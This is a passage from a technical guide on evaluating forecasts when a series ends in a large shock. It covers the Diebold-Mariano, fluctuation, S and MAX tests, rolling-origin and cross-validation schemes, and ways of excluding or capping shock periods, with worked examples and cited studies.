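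2. Estimate σ̂, their long-run standard deviation. If the differentials are unrelated over time, this is the ordinary standard deviation. If neighbouring values tend to move together, the estimate adds their covariances, because related observations carry less information than independent ones.
3. Calculate DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution. At the 5% level, the forecaster rejects equal accuracy when the statistic is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. The threshold is somewhat larger when the sample is small and the correction for autocorrelation (the dependence between neighbouring values) covers many lags.

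The covariances can also make the estimated variance negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples*, found that this often happens in small samples when forecasts are made several steps ahead. The test statistic then cannot be computed, because it uses the square root of the variance. Giving the covariances weights that decline with the distance between observations prevents this.

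### Why an enormous shock cannot be significant

Suppose the loss differential is D in one period and zero in the other T − 1. The mean is D/T. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

D²/T − D²/T² = D²(T − 1)/T².

The standard deviation is therefore about D/√T, and the statistic is

DM ≈ √T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1.

D cancels out because a larger shock scales the average difference and the estimated noise by the same factor. The statistic therefore stays near 1 (or −1 if D is negative) however large the shock is, so the test can never reject on such data.

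With k equal shock values, the same calculation without an autocorrelation correction gives √[k / (1 − k/T)]. For three values among 80 that is 1.77, still below 1.96, while four would give 2.05. But shock quarters usually come in a row, and the correction counts three similar values in neighbouring quarters as fewer than three independent observations. It reduces 1.77 to about 1.2 or 1.1, depending on how many neighbours it takes into account.

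The more serious problem is that a shock can hide an advantage that was clear without it. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026), in *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability*, showed that the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, vanishes when a brief shock is large enough. Suppose one forecast has a steady advantage of μ per period, the noise in the differentials has standard deviation σ, and one period adds a further D. The statistic is then centred near

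(√T μ + D/√T) / √(σ² + D²/T).

With no shock, the t-statistic is √T μ/σ, which grows with the length of the test. As D increases, the t-statistic tends to 1 whatever the value of μ.

In one simulation, μ was 0.65 and σ about 1.34 over 80 quarters, so the formula gives a test statistic of 4.3. Adding a single differential of 52 in favour of the same forecast reduces the statistic to 1.9. Across 10,000 simulated samples, the rejection rate fell from 98% to 12%, although the extra quarter was further evidence for the better forecast.

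According to the formula, the shock starts to dominate the noise when D exceeds σ√T. This threshold is 12 in this simulation and would be 67 with 2,500 daily observations. The problem is therefore most likely in quarterly or annual data, as Iacone and colleagues point out, and less likely in financial markets, where test periods are long.

### The Survey of Professional Forecasters in 2020

Iacone and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US nominal GDP (GDP not adjusted for inflation). They compared the median nowcast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always predicts zero growth. The benchmark is deliberately poor, since it ignores inflation and long-run growth, so any useful test should reject the hypothesis that the two are equally accurate.

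The survey's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the benchmark's for 2000–2019. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 improved the survey's relative accuracy, because it had tracked the collapse and rebound much better than the benchmark, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The numbers differ between versions of the paper.

| | May 2024 version | Later manuscript |
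|---|---|---|
| Error ratio, survey to benchmark, to 2019 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Error ratio including 2020 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| DM statistic to 2019 | −7.27 | −5.76 |
| DM statistic including 2020 | −1.92 | −1.75 |
| 5% threshold including 2020 | ±2.03 | ±2.25 |

In the 2024 version, Iacone and colleagues labelled 0.22 and 0.16 as ratios of RMSEs, but they are ratios of MSEs. The squared RMSEs in the later manuscript give the same ratios. The DM statistics changed because the later manuscript uses a longer autocorrelation correction, but the conclusion is the same.

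The three new quarters raised the survey's average advantage in squared error from 1.3 to 3.2. The advantage was no longer statistically significant, however, because the standard error of that average rose about eightfold, from 0.22 to 1.8.

The test's failure to reject equal accuracy is defensible if the goal is to determine which forecast will have the lower average loss over a long future with occasional crises. That depends mostly on the crises, and one pandemic is weak evidence about them. But failing to reject does not mean that the forecasts were equally accurate. The survey was clearly better in normal times and better by a much larger margin in 2020, so nothing in the record favours the benchmark.

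Another fix changes how the variance is estimated. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study forecasts whose relative accuracy changes over time but may be equal on average. The usual variance estimate counts those changes as noise, so the DM test rejects too rarely. Harvey et al. subtract a local average of the differentials, rather than the overall average, before estimating the variance. Their theory covers gradual changes and a limited number of lasting shifts of bounded size. It does not cover a huge spike lasting one or two quarters, which a local average would mostly smooth away.

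### The fluctuation test

Other tests check for differences in accuracy that last for only part of the test period. One is the fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi (2010) proposed in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*.

1. Choose a window, such as 30% of the test period.
2. Add up the loss differentials in the window and divide by √k × σ̂, where k is the number of periods in the window and σ̂ comes from the whole test period.
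3. Move the window forward one period at a time and repeat.
4. Compare the largest absolute value with a threshold that allows for the search. At the 5% level it is 3.01 for a 30% window and 3.39 for a 10% window.

The test can detect an advantage that does not show up in an overall average. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares two forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate, one that predicts no change and one that uses the difference in interest rates. Their MSEs over the whole period are almost equal, at 0.0245 and 0.0249, but the interest-rate forecast was significantly better in the mid-1980s and not afterwards.

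Rossi recommends the fluctuation test for small, continuous changes. For a single large and lasting switch, she recommends the one-time reversal test, which tries each possible switching date and keeps the strongest result. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the average loss differential.

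A brief shock is a harder case, because the fluctuation test divides by the same inflated σ̂ as the DM test. With one dominant differential, the largest window statistic is about

D / (√k × D/√T) = √(T/k).

The fluctuation test statistic is then 1.8 for a 30% window and 3.2 for a 10% window, both below their thresholds. Three equal shock quarters out of 80, with a short autocorrelation correction, give about 2.2 and 3.8, so only the narrow window detects them. The strongest statistics in the survey data, with 2020 included, were close to these values, at −2.38 for the wide window and −3.72 for the narrow one. The 2024 version of the paper tried only the wide window, which made the fluctuation test look less useful than it was.

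Narrow windows also have a drawback, because the theory behind the thresholds assumes that a window holds a substantial part of the data. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, very narrow windows produced unreliable rejection rates. In simulations by Iacone and colleagues, however, the wide window did worse. With moderately autocorrelated differentials and no true difference, the test should have rejected 5% of the time, but it rejected 14.5% of the time with the wide window and 7.2% with the narrow one.

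### The S test, when the date of the shock is known

*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) introduced the S test for a change that affects only the last few observations, or even just one. The older Chow test needs normally distributed, independent errors in this situation, even when the full sample is large. The S test avoids that assumption by using the earlier observations to show how much variation is typical. Iacone and colleagues apply it to loss differentials in three steps when the shock falls in the final period.

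1. Take the last differential, subtract the average of all the differentials, and square the result.
2. For each earlier period, subtract the average of the other earlier differentials and square the result.
3. Reject stability at the 5% level if the value for the last period exceeds 95% of the earlier ones.

When a shock lasts three quarters, the test compares blocks of three quarters. In the survey data, the 2020 differentials' deviations from the average sum to about −151. Squaring that sum and dividing by three gives roughly 7,580, which is close to the published 7,576 and far above the threshold of 10.9 from the earlier blocks.

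The S test requires a date chosen in advance, a shock that is short relative to the sample, and differentials whose distribution was stable beforehand. Andrews suggested weighting the observations for autocorrelation, with weights estimated from the whole sample. When the sample includes an enormous shock, these weights reduce the shock's effect on the statistic, much as σ̂ does in the DM test, and the test can miss the shock. With those weights, the survey statistic was 0.21, below its threshold of 1.92. With weights estimated from the years before 2020, it was 3,060, against a threshold of 3.6. Leaving the observations unweighted also avoids the problem.

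### The MAX procedure, when the date is unknown

The MAX procedure doesn't require the exact date of the shock. The forecaster finds the largest squared loss differential in a calm training period, then watches for a larger one later. Iacone and colleagues adapted the procedure from a method for detecting periods when stock returns are predictable.

Its false-alarm rate is 3.6%. If nothing has changed, the largest of 83 quarterly values is equally likely to fall in any quarter, so the chance that it falls in the last three is 3/83. In the survey data, the largest absolute differential was 6.0 before 2020 and 96.8 in 2020.

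The procedure assumes that the training period contains no shock and that the differentials are otherwise stable, with only limited dependence over time. Longer monitoring also raises the false-alarm rate. After 80 quarters of training and 20 of monitoring, the rate would be 20/100, or 20%.

### What each test detects

The table shows how often each test rejected in Iacone and colleagues' simulations of 80 quarters. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3, and the shock, when there was one, covered the last three quarters.

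| Steady advantage | Extra advantage in each shock quarter | DM | Fluctuation, 10% window | Fluctuation, 30% window | S | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 98% | 55% | 89% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.65 | 13 | 67% | 99% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 26 | 0.6% | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The DM test is the best at detecting a steady advantage but fails once the shock is large. The S test and the MAX procedure work when the shock is large but do not detect a steady advantage on its own. Knowing the shock's date helps when the shock is small. When the extra advantage was only 2.08 per quarter, the S test, which uses the date, detected it 72% of the time, compared with 39% for the MAX procedure, which does not.

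Rejection by the S test or the MAX procedure shows that the shock period was unusual, but not that one model handles shocks better. Suppose two models are equally accurate on average and a crisis makes both sets of errors ten times larger. The differences between their squared errors become about a hundred times larger, with signs that depend on chance, and both tests will probably reject. In the simulations for the 2024 version, when one forecast became unusually precise in the final period, neither test rejected more often than its false-alarm rate.

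The two kinds of test therefore work best together. Iacone and colleagues recommend treating the shock separately, and the S test or the MAX procedure can justify doing so. A DM test on the remaining periods can then show whether one forecast was better in normal times. Neither kind of test can show which model would do better in the next crisis.

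## Rolling-origin evaluation, step by step

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats a forecast from many successive dates, called origins, so the score doesn't depend on a single stretch of data. For one series, it gives many errors at each horizon, where a single split gives only one. When the series ends in a shock, the extra origins reduce the shock's share of the score but don't remove it. The test's settings determine which errors the shock affects. The method is also known as time series cross-validation, walk-forward validation or prequential evaluation.

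### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of data and needs forecasts for each of the next twelve months.

1. Choose the horizons and the error measure to match how people will use the forecasts. Here the horizons are 1 to 12 months.
2. Choose the first origin, late enough for every model to have adequate training data. Here it is month 60.
3. Cut the data at the origin, and remove anything the forecaster would not have had on that date.
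4. Fit each model to what remains, repeating any scaling, decomposition or tuning. The alternative is to keep the old coefficients and only feed in the new observations.
5. Forecast every horizon, and store each error with its origin, target date and horizon.
6. Move the origin forward by a fixed step, such as one month, and return to step 3.
7. After the last origin, average the errors separately for each horizon.

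With T observations, a first origin t₀, a longest horizon H and a step of s, the number of origins with a complete test window is

(T − H − t₀) / s + 1, rounded down.

The example has (120 − 12 − 60) / 1 + 1 = 49 origins, which give 49 errors at each horizon and 588 in all.

The test windows can run past the end of the data. The R Project documentation for ro(), a function that runs this procedure, gives an example with 25 observations and three horizons. Eight origins, from the 15th observation to the 22nd, produce eight errors at every horizon. Starting at the 17th instead gives the first model two more observations, but the last two windows are incomplete, which leaves eight errors at horizon 1, seven at horizon 2 and six at horizon 3.

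### Settings for a series that ends in a shock

**First origin.** An early first origin adds normal months to the test, which reduces the shock's share of it, but leaves a smaller first training set. Li (2026) proved in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* that this trade-off is unavoidable when training data must come before test data. The smallest training set and the tested period together cannot be longer than the whole series. With 120 months of data and a first training set of 60, a forecaster can test at most 60 months. An expanding window can test all 60, and no other time-ordered design can test more without a smaller first training set.

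Moving the forecast origin forward in steps of one period uses every available origin. Larger steps save computing time but can make the result depend on the choice of starting date. If a forecaster makes one-month forecasts every third month, a three-month shock contributes exactly one error, and the starting date determines whether that error comes from the fall, the trough or the start of the rebound.

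Widely spaced origins can also give a shock too much weight. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model*, a 2026 paper on South African wind stations, uses five origins and tests forecasts for the ten days after each, so its test covers 50 of the 1,818 days in the record. If freak weather had filled the last ten days, it would have made up 0.6% of the record but 20% of the test.

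**Refitting or updating.** The test should follow the routine the forecaster will use in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and similar models at every origin, but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. The difference matters most once the shock is in the training data. Refitting lets the shock change the coefficients, as happened to the autoregressive model of euro-area GDP in 2020. Updating leaves the coefficients unchanged, but the model still receives the shock values as inputs.

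**Expanding or rolling window.** If the shock fills the last three of the 120 months, it makes up 2.5% of an expanding window but 12.5% of a 24-month rolling window. After two more years, the rolling window no longer includes the shock.

If the shock turns out to be a level shift, the rolling window adapts faster than the expanding one. Suppose a series is 100 for 120 months and then 84 for 12. A forecast equal to the training mean would be 92.0 with the 24-month rolling window and 98.5 with the expanding window.

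*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, a 2025 paper, treats the expanding window as the only reasonable option for its short weekly series. As a compromise, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest expanding the window until it is long enough and then rolling it.

Researchers can also search over window lengths, as they can over split positions. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies with windows from 42 to 104 quarters and from 93 to 216 months. Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample, then compare the largest or average value with a threshold that accounts for the search. The basic test assumes that the data are stationary when the models are equally accurate, and a late shock can violate this assumption.

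**Gap.** A gap between the training data and the first target is necessary when figures come out late or when the target takes time to complete. If the target is total sales over the next twelve months, a forecaster at the end of June 2019 knows that total only for starting dates up to June 2018. Li shows that training on later starting dates would use sales that had not yet happened.

### Which horizons the shock affects

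When every test window is complete, a shock at the end of the data affects only the errors at the longest horizons. In the 120-month example, the last origin is month 108, so the last one-month forecast is for month 109 and the last twelve-month forecast is for month 120. If the shock fills months 118 to 120, it affects three errors at horizon 12, two at horizon 11, one at horizon 10 and none at shorter horizons.

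Suppose a model misses by 2 in every normal month and by 16 in every shock month, whatever the horizon. Its RMSE still differs across horizons, which makes its accuracy appear to depend on the horizon.

| Horizon | Shock errors, complete windows | RMSE | Shock errors, incomplete windows allowed | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 49 | 2.0 | 3 of 60 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0 of 49 | 2.0 | 3 of 52 | 4.3 |
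| 10 | 1 of 49 | 3.0 | 3 of 51 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 2 of 49 | 3.8 | 3 of 50 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 3 of 49 | 4.4 | 3 of 49 | 4.4 |

With complete windows, the model seems to be reliable for nine months and then to deteriorate sharply. A forecaster might wrongly conclude that the model cannot forecast more than nine months ahead, or combine it with another model for the last three horizons. Averaging over all horizons hides the problem because only 6 of 588 errors come from the shock, though those six account for 40% of total squared error.

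Allowing incomplete windows includes shock errors at every horizon, so the RMSE is more even across horizons but too high for normal months at all of them. Scoring every horizon on the same target months gives a cleaner comparison. For months 72 to 120, the one-month forecasts start from months 71 to 119 and the twelve-month forecasts from months 60 to 108. Every horizon then has three shock errors out of 49, and any remaining difference in RMSE comes from the horizon.

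In *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks*, Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) use this design for weekly organ transplants in the United States and Italy. For each week in the test period, they fit the model separately to data ending 4, 8 and 12 weeks earlier, then forecast that week from each fit. All three horizons are therefore tested on the same weeks.

Because the table's first design uses only complete windows, none of its forecasts starts later than month 108, so none starts during the shock. The next forecast the user needs starts from month 120, with the shock in its training data. The test contains no example of that situation, which needs separate treatment.

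### How many normal periods outweigh a shock

In the earlier example, quarterly model A misses by 1 in normal quarters and by 8 in shock quarters, while model B misses by 1.5 and 6. B won that test, which covered four quarters, two of them in the shock. Suppose a rolling-origin evaluation of one-quarter forecasts extends the test to forty quarters, still with two in the shock.

- MSE of A = (38 × 1 + 2 × 64) / 40 = 4.15
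- MSE of B = (38 × 2.25 + 2 × 36) / 40 ≈ 3.94

B still ranks first after ten years of quarterly tests, although A was more accurate in 38 of the 40 quarters.

A's squared error is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 lower than the other model's in each normal quarter and 64 − 36 = 28 higher in each shock quarter. A therefore needs more than 56 / 1.25 = 44.8 normal quarters to make up for two shock quarters. With 45, its total squared error is 173, compared with 173.25 for the other model. With a third shock quarter, A would need 68 normal quarters, or seventeen years.

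Many series are not that long. Even when they are, the winner depends on how much history the forecaster happened to include. For ranking models in normal times, separating the shock targets is more direct than collecting decades of data to outweigh them.

### Origins that imitate the real task

A few well-chosen origins can be more useful than many arbitrary ones. In *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2022) combined 16 Bayesian models to estimate how many people would have died in 40 industrialised countries from mid-February 2020 to mid-February 2021 without the pandemic. They subtracted this estimate from the actual deaths to get the excess.

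Kontis and colleagues tested their approach by repeating the forecast from mid-February 2017, 2018 and 2019, because nobody can observe what 2020 would have been like without the pandemic. At each origin, they trained the models on the earlier data and forecast the next 52 weeks.

| Origin | Average error | Average absolute error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.8% | 8.5% | 97% |
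| 2018 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 94% |
| 2019 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 98% |
| All three | 1.5% | 8.4% | 96% |

Forecasts from these origins match the real one in season and length, and their test periods don't overlap. The last test period ended just as the pandemic began to affect deaths. An average error of 1.5% is small compared with the 15% rise in deaths that the study attributes to the pandemic, but large compared with the changes of under 2% estimated for Norway and South Korea.

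The test's three origins cover only three winters, so one unusual influenza season could affect a third of the result. The design also needs long series, so Kontis and colleagues left out seven countries whose data were too short. One was the United States, which accounted for 623,100 of the estimated 1,410,300 excess deaths, or 44%.

The forecast was meant to describe a normal year, so testing it only on normal years was right. Someone forecasting actual deaths in 2021 could use the same three origins, but the results would apply only if mortality returned to its old pattern.

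### Cross-validation for time series

K-fold cross-validation tests the model on every observation once. The analyst divides the data into K parts, usually five or ten, then holds out each part in turn and trains the model on the rest. The method uses short series efficiently, but most of the tests use training data from after the test period.

- **Shuffled:** the analyst assigns observations to the parts at random.
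- **Blocked:** each part is a continuous stretch of time.
- **hv-blocked:** the analyst also removes the observations on either side of the test block from the training data, so that training and test data are less closely related.

The word "blocked" has another meaning in some papers. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, a 2026 paper on a Canadian ship, splits the record into three blocks, trains on the first 90% of each, and tests on the last 10% of the same block. This keeps the time order and measures how well a model works within one voyage or season.

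Li shows why shuffling is risky. He simulated 3,000 independent random returns and tried to predict the sum of the next 20, which is impossible because the returns are independent. His model copied the outcome of the most similar moment in the training data. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes should have been zero. It was 0.32 with shuffled five-fold cross-validation, 0.004 with the blocked version, and 0.017 with an expanding-window evaluation that left a gap of 20 periods.

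The shuffled result came from overlap between the sums. Neighbouring sums share 19 of their 20 returns, and shuffling usually puts a test observation's neighbours in the training data. In the blocked version, this happens only near block edges.

When blocked cross-validation splits 120 months into five blocks, only the last block contains the shock as a target. The shock therefore accounts for 3 of 120 errors, compared with 3 of 49 in rolling-origin evaluation. But the models for the other four blocks are all trained on data that include the shock, which may make their forecasts for the normal years before it less accurate.

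### Evidence on the choice of scheme

Most of the evidence in favour of cross-validation comes from stationary series. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez (2012) found that it estimated a model's error more accurately than a single split, and recommended blocked cross-validation. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) explained why ordinary K-fold cross-validation can work for purely autoregressive models. If a model's errors are uncorrelated, training it on observations next to the test points gives it no unfair advantage.

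Simulations of 1,000 series from each of three stationary processes, with 200 values per series, supported the theory. When a model leaves some dependence unexplained, cross-validation underestimates the error. An analyst can check for remaining dependence by applying the Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation to the errors. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*, an R function for cross-validating autoregressions, includes this test and an option for blocked folds.

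Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, extended the comparison to real data. They tested eleven schemes on 62 series, mostly a few thousand half-hourly, hourly or daily values long. They used each scheme to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of a series, then refitted the model on all of that 70% and measured its true error on the remaining 30%.

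A repeated holdout with ten random origins gave the most accurate error estimates overall. It trained on the 60% of the series before each origin and tested on the next 10%, so it is a form of rolling-origin evaluation with a rolling window. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the true error, while the time-ordered schemes tended to overestimate it. Shuffled cross-validation was the most accurate scheme for the 31 stationary series but among the worst for the 31 non-stationary series, where the single and repeated holdouts were the best.

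They also reran the three simulated processes. Cross-validation generally beat the single split, as in the earlier work. The rolling-origin schemes were the most accurate on an autoregressive process but the least accurate on a moving-average process.

These results support keeping the time order when conditions change, but they don't show that the latest data are a good test after a shock. A holdout at the end of the first 70% of the data comes right before the final 30%, so it tends to resemble that final part when change is gradual. If the holdout had contained a brief shock, its position would not have made it representative. Hewamalage and colleagues also object that several of the models could not handle trends or level changes. A different choice of models might have changed the ranking of the schemes.

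### Choosing a model is a different test

A scheme can estimate errors badly and still rank the models correctly, for example by underestimating every error by the same amount. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) therefore measured how well ten schemes choose between 50 models in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, using 3,111 series, mostly daily ones from the M4 forecasting competition, which took place before the pandemic.

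The schemes picked the best model only 7 to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. A wrong choice usually made the forecasts only slightly less accurate. The table shows how much higher the chosen model's RMSE was than the best model's, as a median across series.

| Scheme | All series | Under 1,000 observations | Over 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window, ten blocks | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
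| Expanding window, early origins dropped | 0.35% | 1.39% | 0.30% |
| Rolling window, one block long | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

Using a single holdout roughly doubles the loss, which is the clearest result. The other schemes differ little compared with the variation between series, so their differences are weak grounds for preferring one of them.

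The follow-up study also compared two ways of pooling results across test periods. One averages each model's errors. The other ranks the models within each period and averages the ranks, so an extreme period counts no more than any other. The two methods were similarly accurate on these data, but the choice could matter much more after a shock. In the forty-quarter example, model A ranks first in 38 quarters and second in two, for an average rank of 1.05 against 1.95 for B. Ranking therefore favors A, reversing the MSE result, but it ignores how much more accurate B was during the shock.

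These studies used standard machine-learning methods of the 2010s, such as random forests and small neural networks. The results may not extend to foundation models, because moving the origin back to 2018 does not remove data from 2020 from their training data.

### Newer comparisons

Two comparisons from 2026 differ on whether a single split is good enough. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* applies four validation schemes to the same ensemble of decision trees. The RMSE, as a percentage of a reference level of output, was 11.69% with a single chronological test year, 11.63% with rolling origins and monthly retraining, and 11.61% with cross-validation that kept whole days together. Shuffled cross-validation gave 11.02%, which understates the error by about 6%.

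*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) found a much larger difference for particulate pollution at one station in Elche, Spain. With a single split, tested on 2023 data, XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, had 23 to 30% lower error than persistence at every horizon from one to seven days.

The evaluation then used 47 monthly origins from 2020 to 2023. XGBoost's error was on average 19% higher than persistence's at one day and 2% higher at three days. From five days onwards, it was 7 to 14% lower. At one day, XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. SARIMA, a seasonal autoregressive model, beat both at every horizon.

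The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the title suggests. García Crespi and colleagues did not report SARIMA's results on the single split, so the only ranking known to have changed is that of XGBoost and persistence. The two tests also covered different years. XGBoost had six years of training data in the single split, but at the earliest rolling origins it had only three, with nearly half the days of 2017 missing. Scoring the rolling forecasts for 2023 alone would have shown how much of the change came from the evaluation method.

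The solar and pollution results are compatible. The solar data were apparently similar from year to year, so adding origins made little difference. The choice of years and training data mattered more for the pollution data, which had episodes of Saharan dust and an uneven record. A series that ends in a shock is more like the pollution data.

### Bayesian leave-future-out validation

A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution for each future value, so an evaluation can score the whole distribution. Leave-future-out validation does this at successive origins. For one-step forecasts, the score is

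log p(y_{t+1} | y₁, …, y_t), added up over all origins t,

where p is the probability density that the model assigned to the actual outcome. A higher total is better. This is rolling-origin evaluation with a different loss. The more common leave-one-out method predicts each observation from all the others, including later ones.

Refitting a Bayesian model at every origin can be slow, so analysts often fit it once and then reweight its simulated parameter values as each new observation arrives. This shortcut fails when a few simulated values receive nearly all the weight, and the analyst then has to refit. This is likely to happen during a shock, because a single extreme observation can move the estimates a long way.

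The score is also sensitive to the tails of the forecast distribution. Suppose two models make the same point forecasts, missing by 2 in normal months and by 16 in a shock month. One uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the other uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, which makes extreme values more likely.

| Distribution | Score in a normal month | Score in the shock month |
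|---|---|---|
| Normal | −2.11 | −33.61 |
| Student's t | −2.27 | −7.91 |

The t distribution gains 25.7 in the shock month and loses 0.16 in each normal month, so it would take more than 13 years of normal months to erase its lead. Preferring it may be sensible, since it allowed for something that happened. But the total is little help in judging which model describes normal months better, so it helps to look at the scores month by month.

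### What more origins cannot fix

**Errors overlap.** Forecasts from neighbouring origins cover many of the same events, so their errors are not independent. For a random walk, the error of a twelve-month naive forecast is the sum of twelve monthly changes. Li's formula for such sums gives a correlation of (12 − 1) / 12 ≈ 0.92 between the errors from neighbouring months. 49 such errors contain roughly as much information about the average error as four independent ones. Expanding training sets add to the dependence, because every later set contains all the earlier ones. Significance tests have to allow for this dependence.

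**Early training sets are short.** In the wind-speed evaluation, the first model trained on 80 days of data and the last on 1,447. Because 80 days is less than a full year, the first model could not learn the seasons. Li shows that tests on small training sets tend to favour simple models, since complex ones usually need more data to reach their full accuracy. He recommends plotting the error against the size of the training set instead of reporting only the average. If a complex model is still improving at the last origin, its average error understates how accurate it has become.

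Dropping the early origins is another option, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the 2021 study by Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, for short series, it made no difference when they averaged errors and reduced the loss from 1.44% to 1.30% when they averaged ranks. For long series, it made the choice of model slightly worse. After a late shock, dropping early origins also removes normal periods from the evaluation and gives the shock more weight.

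**Early origins may test conditions that no longer exist.** A model can have a good average because it did well under those conditions, like the interest-rate forecast of the pound that worked in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Extending the test backwards to dilute a shock makes this more likely. A plot of errors by origin shows whether a model's advantage is recent.

**Today's data may differ from what forecasters had at the time.** Statistical offices revise many series after first publication. Suppose an office first reported June sales of 97 and later revised the figure to 100. An evaluation that uses today's file gives the July forecaster 100, which nobody had in July. The latest weeks of a series are often the least complete. For US deaths, Kontis and colleagues used counts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had adjusted for late reports. A strict evaluation would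 use the figures as they stood at each origin, where an archive exists.

If the 120-month evaluation allows incomplete windows, the three shock months produce 36 errors, three at each of twelve horizons, but all 36 come from the same shock. A model whose forecasts happened to be biased in the direction of the shock will look good on many of them at once. A smaller step or more horizons would only add more errors from that shock.

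## Leaving the shock out of the score, or scoring it separately

Adding forecast origins doesn't add more shocks to the data, so many forecasters decide for themselves how much the shock should count. They end the test before it, keep it in the training data but not among the targets, cap the largest errors, or report it separately. The choice can determine which model scores better. In the forty-quarter example, model A misses by 1 in the 38 normal quarters and by 8 in the two shock quarters, while model B misses by 1.5 and 6. Model B has the lower mean squared error over all forty quarters, but model A has the lower one when the shock quarters are left out.

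| Treatment of the two shock quarters | MSE of A | MSE of B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them like any others | 4.15 | 3.94 | B |
| Leave them out | 1.00 | 2.25 | A |
| Cap every error at 3 | 1.40 | 2.59 | A |
| Score nothing else | 64 | 36 | B |

### Ending the test before the shock

The forecaster picks the last date that the shock could not have affected and evaluates the models as if the data stopped there. If that date is December 2019, the last twelve-month forecast starts from December 2018. Tuning also has to use only data up to that date, or the shock will still influence the settings.

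*Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (Vollset, Ababneh and colleagues, 2024) apparently tested its Global Burden of Disease forecasts on 2010–19, which excludes the pandemic, and capped extreme errors at the 95% level. However, a ten-year test provides no evidence about errors 28 years ahead, with or without a pandemic.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compares foundation models with standard econometric models on 120 monthly US series. Its forecasts run from 1985 to 2022, but its main results stop in December 2019 so that the pandemic does not dominate them.

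The drawback is that the test period gets older every year. Someone who uses a test ending in 2019 to choose a model in late 2026 has no evidence of how the model handled the recovery or the inflation that followed.

### Keeping the shock in training but not as a target

This method keeps the later data in the test.

1. List the shock dates before comparing the models.
2. Run the rolling-origin evaluation as usual, leaving any shock values in the training data.
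3. Delete every error whose target date is on the list, for all the models and the benchmark.
4. Count the errors that remain at each horizon.

Leaving the shock out of the score differs from ending the test early only once there are data from after the shock. In the 120-month example, the shock fills months 118 to 120. Any forecast that starts during the shock also targets a month in the shock, so deleting those targets leaves the same errors as ending the test at month 117. With another year of data, the score also includes forecasts that start in the shock and target months in the recovery.

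Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) used this method in *MACROCAST* to test a small foundation model for the US economy. They trained it on simulated series, some from econometric models fitted only to the data available at each date, so the model could not have learned about the pandemic in advance. The test covers 123 monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024. It excludes all forecasts of January–June 2020 but keeps those months in the training data for later forecasts.

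Six months are only 2% of the test period, but if a model's errors in those months were ten times their normal size, those months would account for two-thirds of its total squared error. MACROCAST's advantage over its benchmark, a first-order autoregression that predicts each value from the one before, is small by comparison. For the median series, MACROCAST's RMSE was 2.9% lower one month ahead and 0.5% lower twelve months ahead.

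Leaving the pandemic targets out of the score does not remove all of the pandemic's influence. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the benchmark every month on an expanding window, so the extreme values of 2020 could distort its coefficients from then on, as they did for the autoregressive model of euro-area GDP. That would make MACROCAST look better in the months that are still scored.

A score that leaves out 2020 still reflects earlier crises. MACROCAST's clearest gains, for employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate, came around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008–09. The benchmark was hard to beat in the calm years between crises. A ranking for normal times would therefore have to leave out 2008–09 as well, while a ranking that allows for crises would have to include 2020.

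### Capping extreme errors

A cap keeps every target but limits how much each can count. The forecaster chooses a maximum error, replaces any larger error with that maximum, and averages as usual. Statisticians call this winsorizing, as distinct from trimming, which deletes the largest errors.

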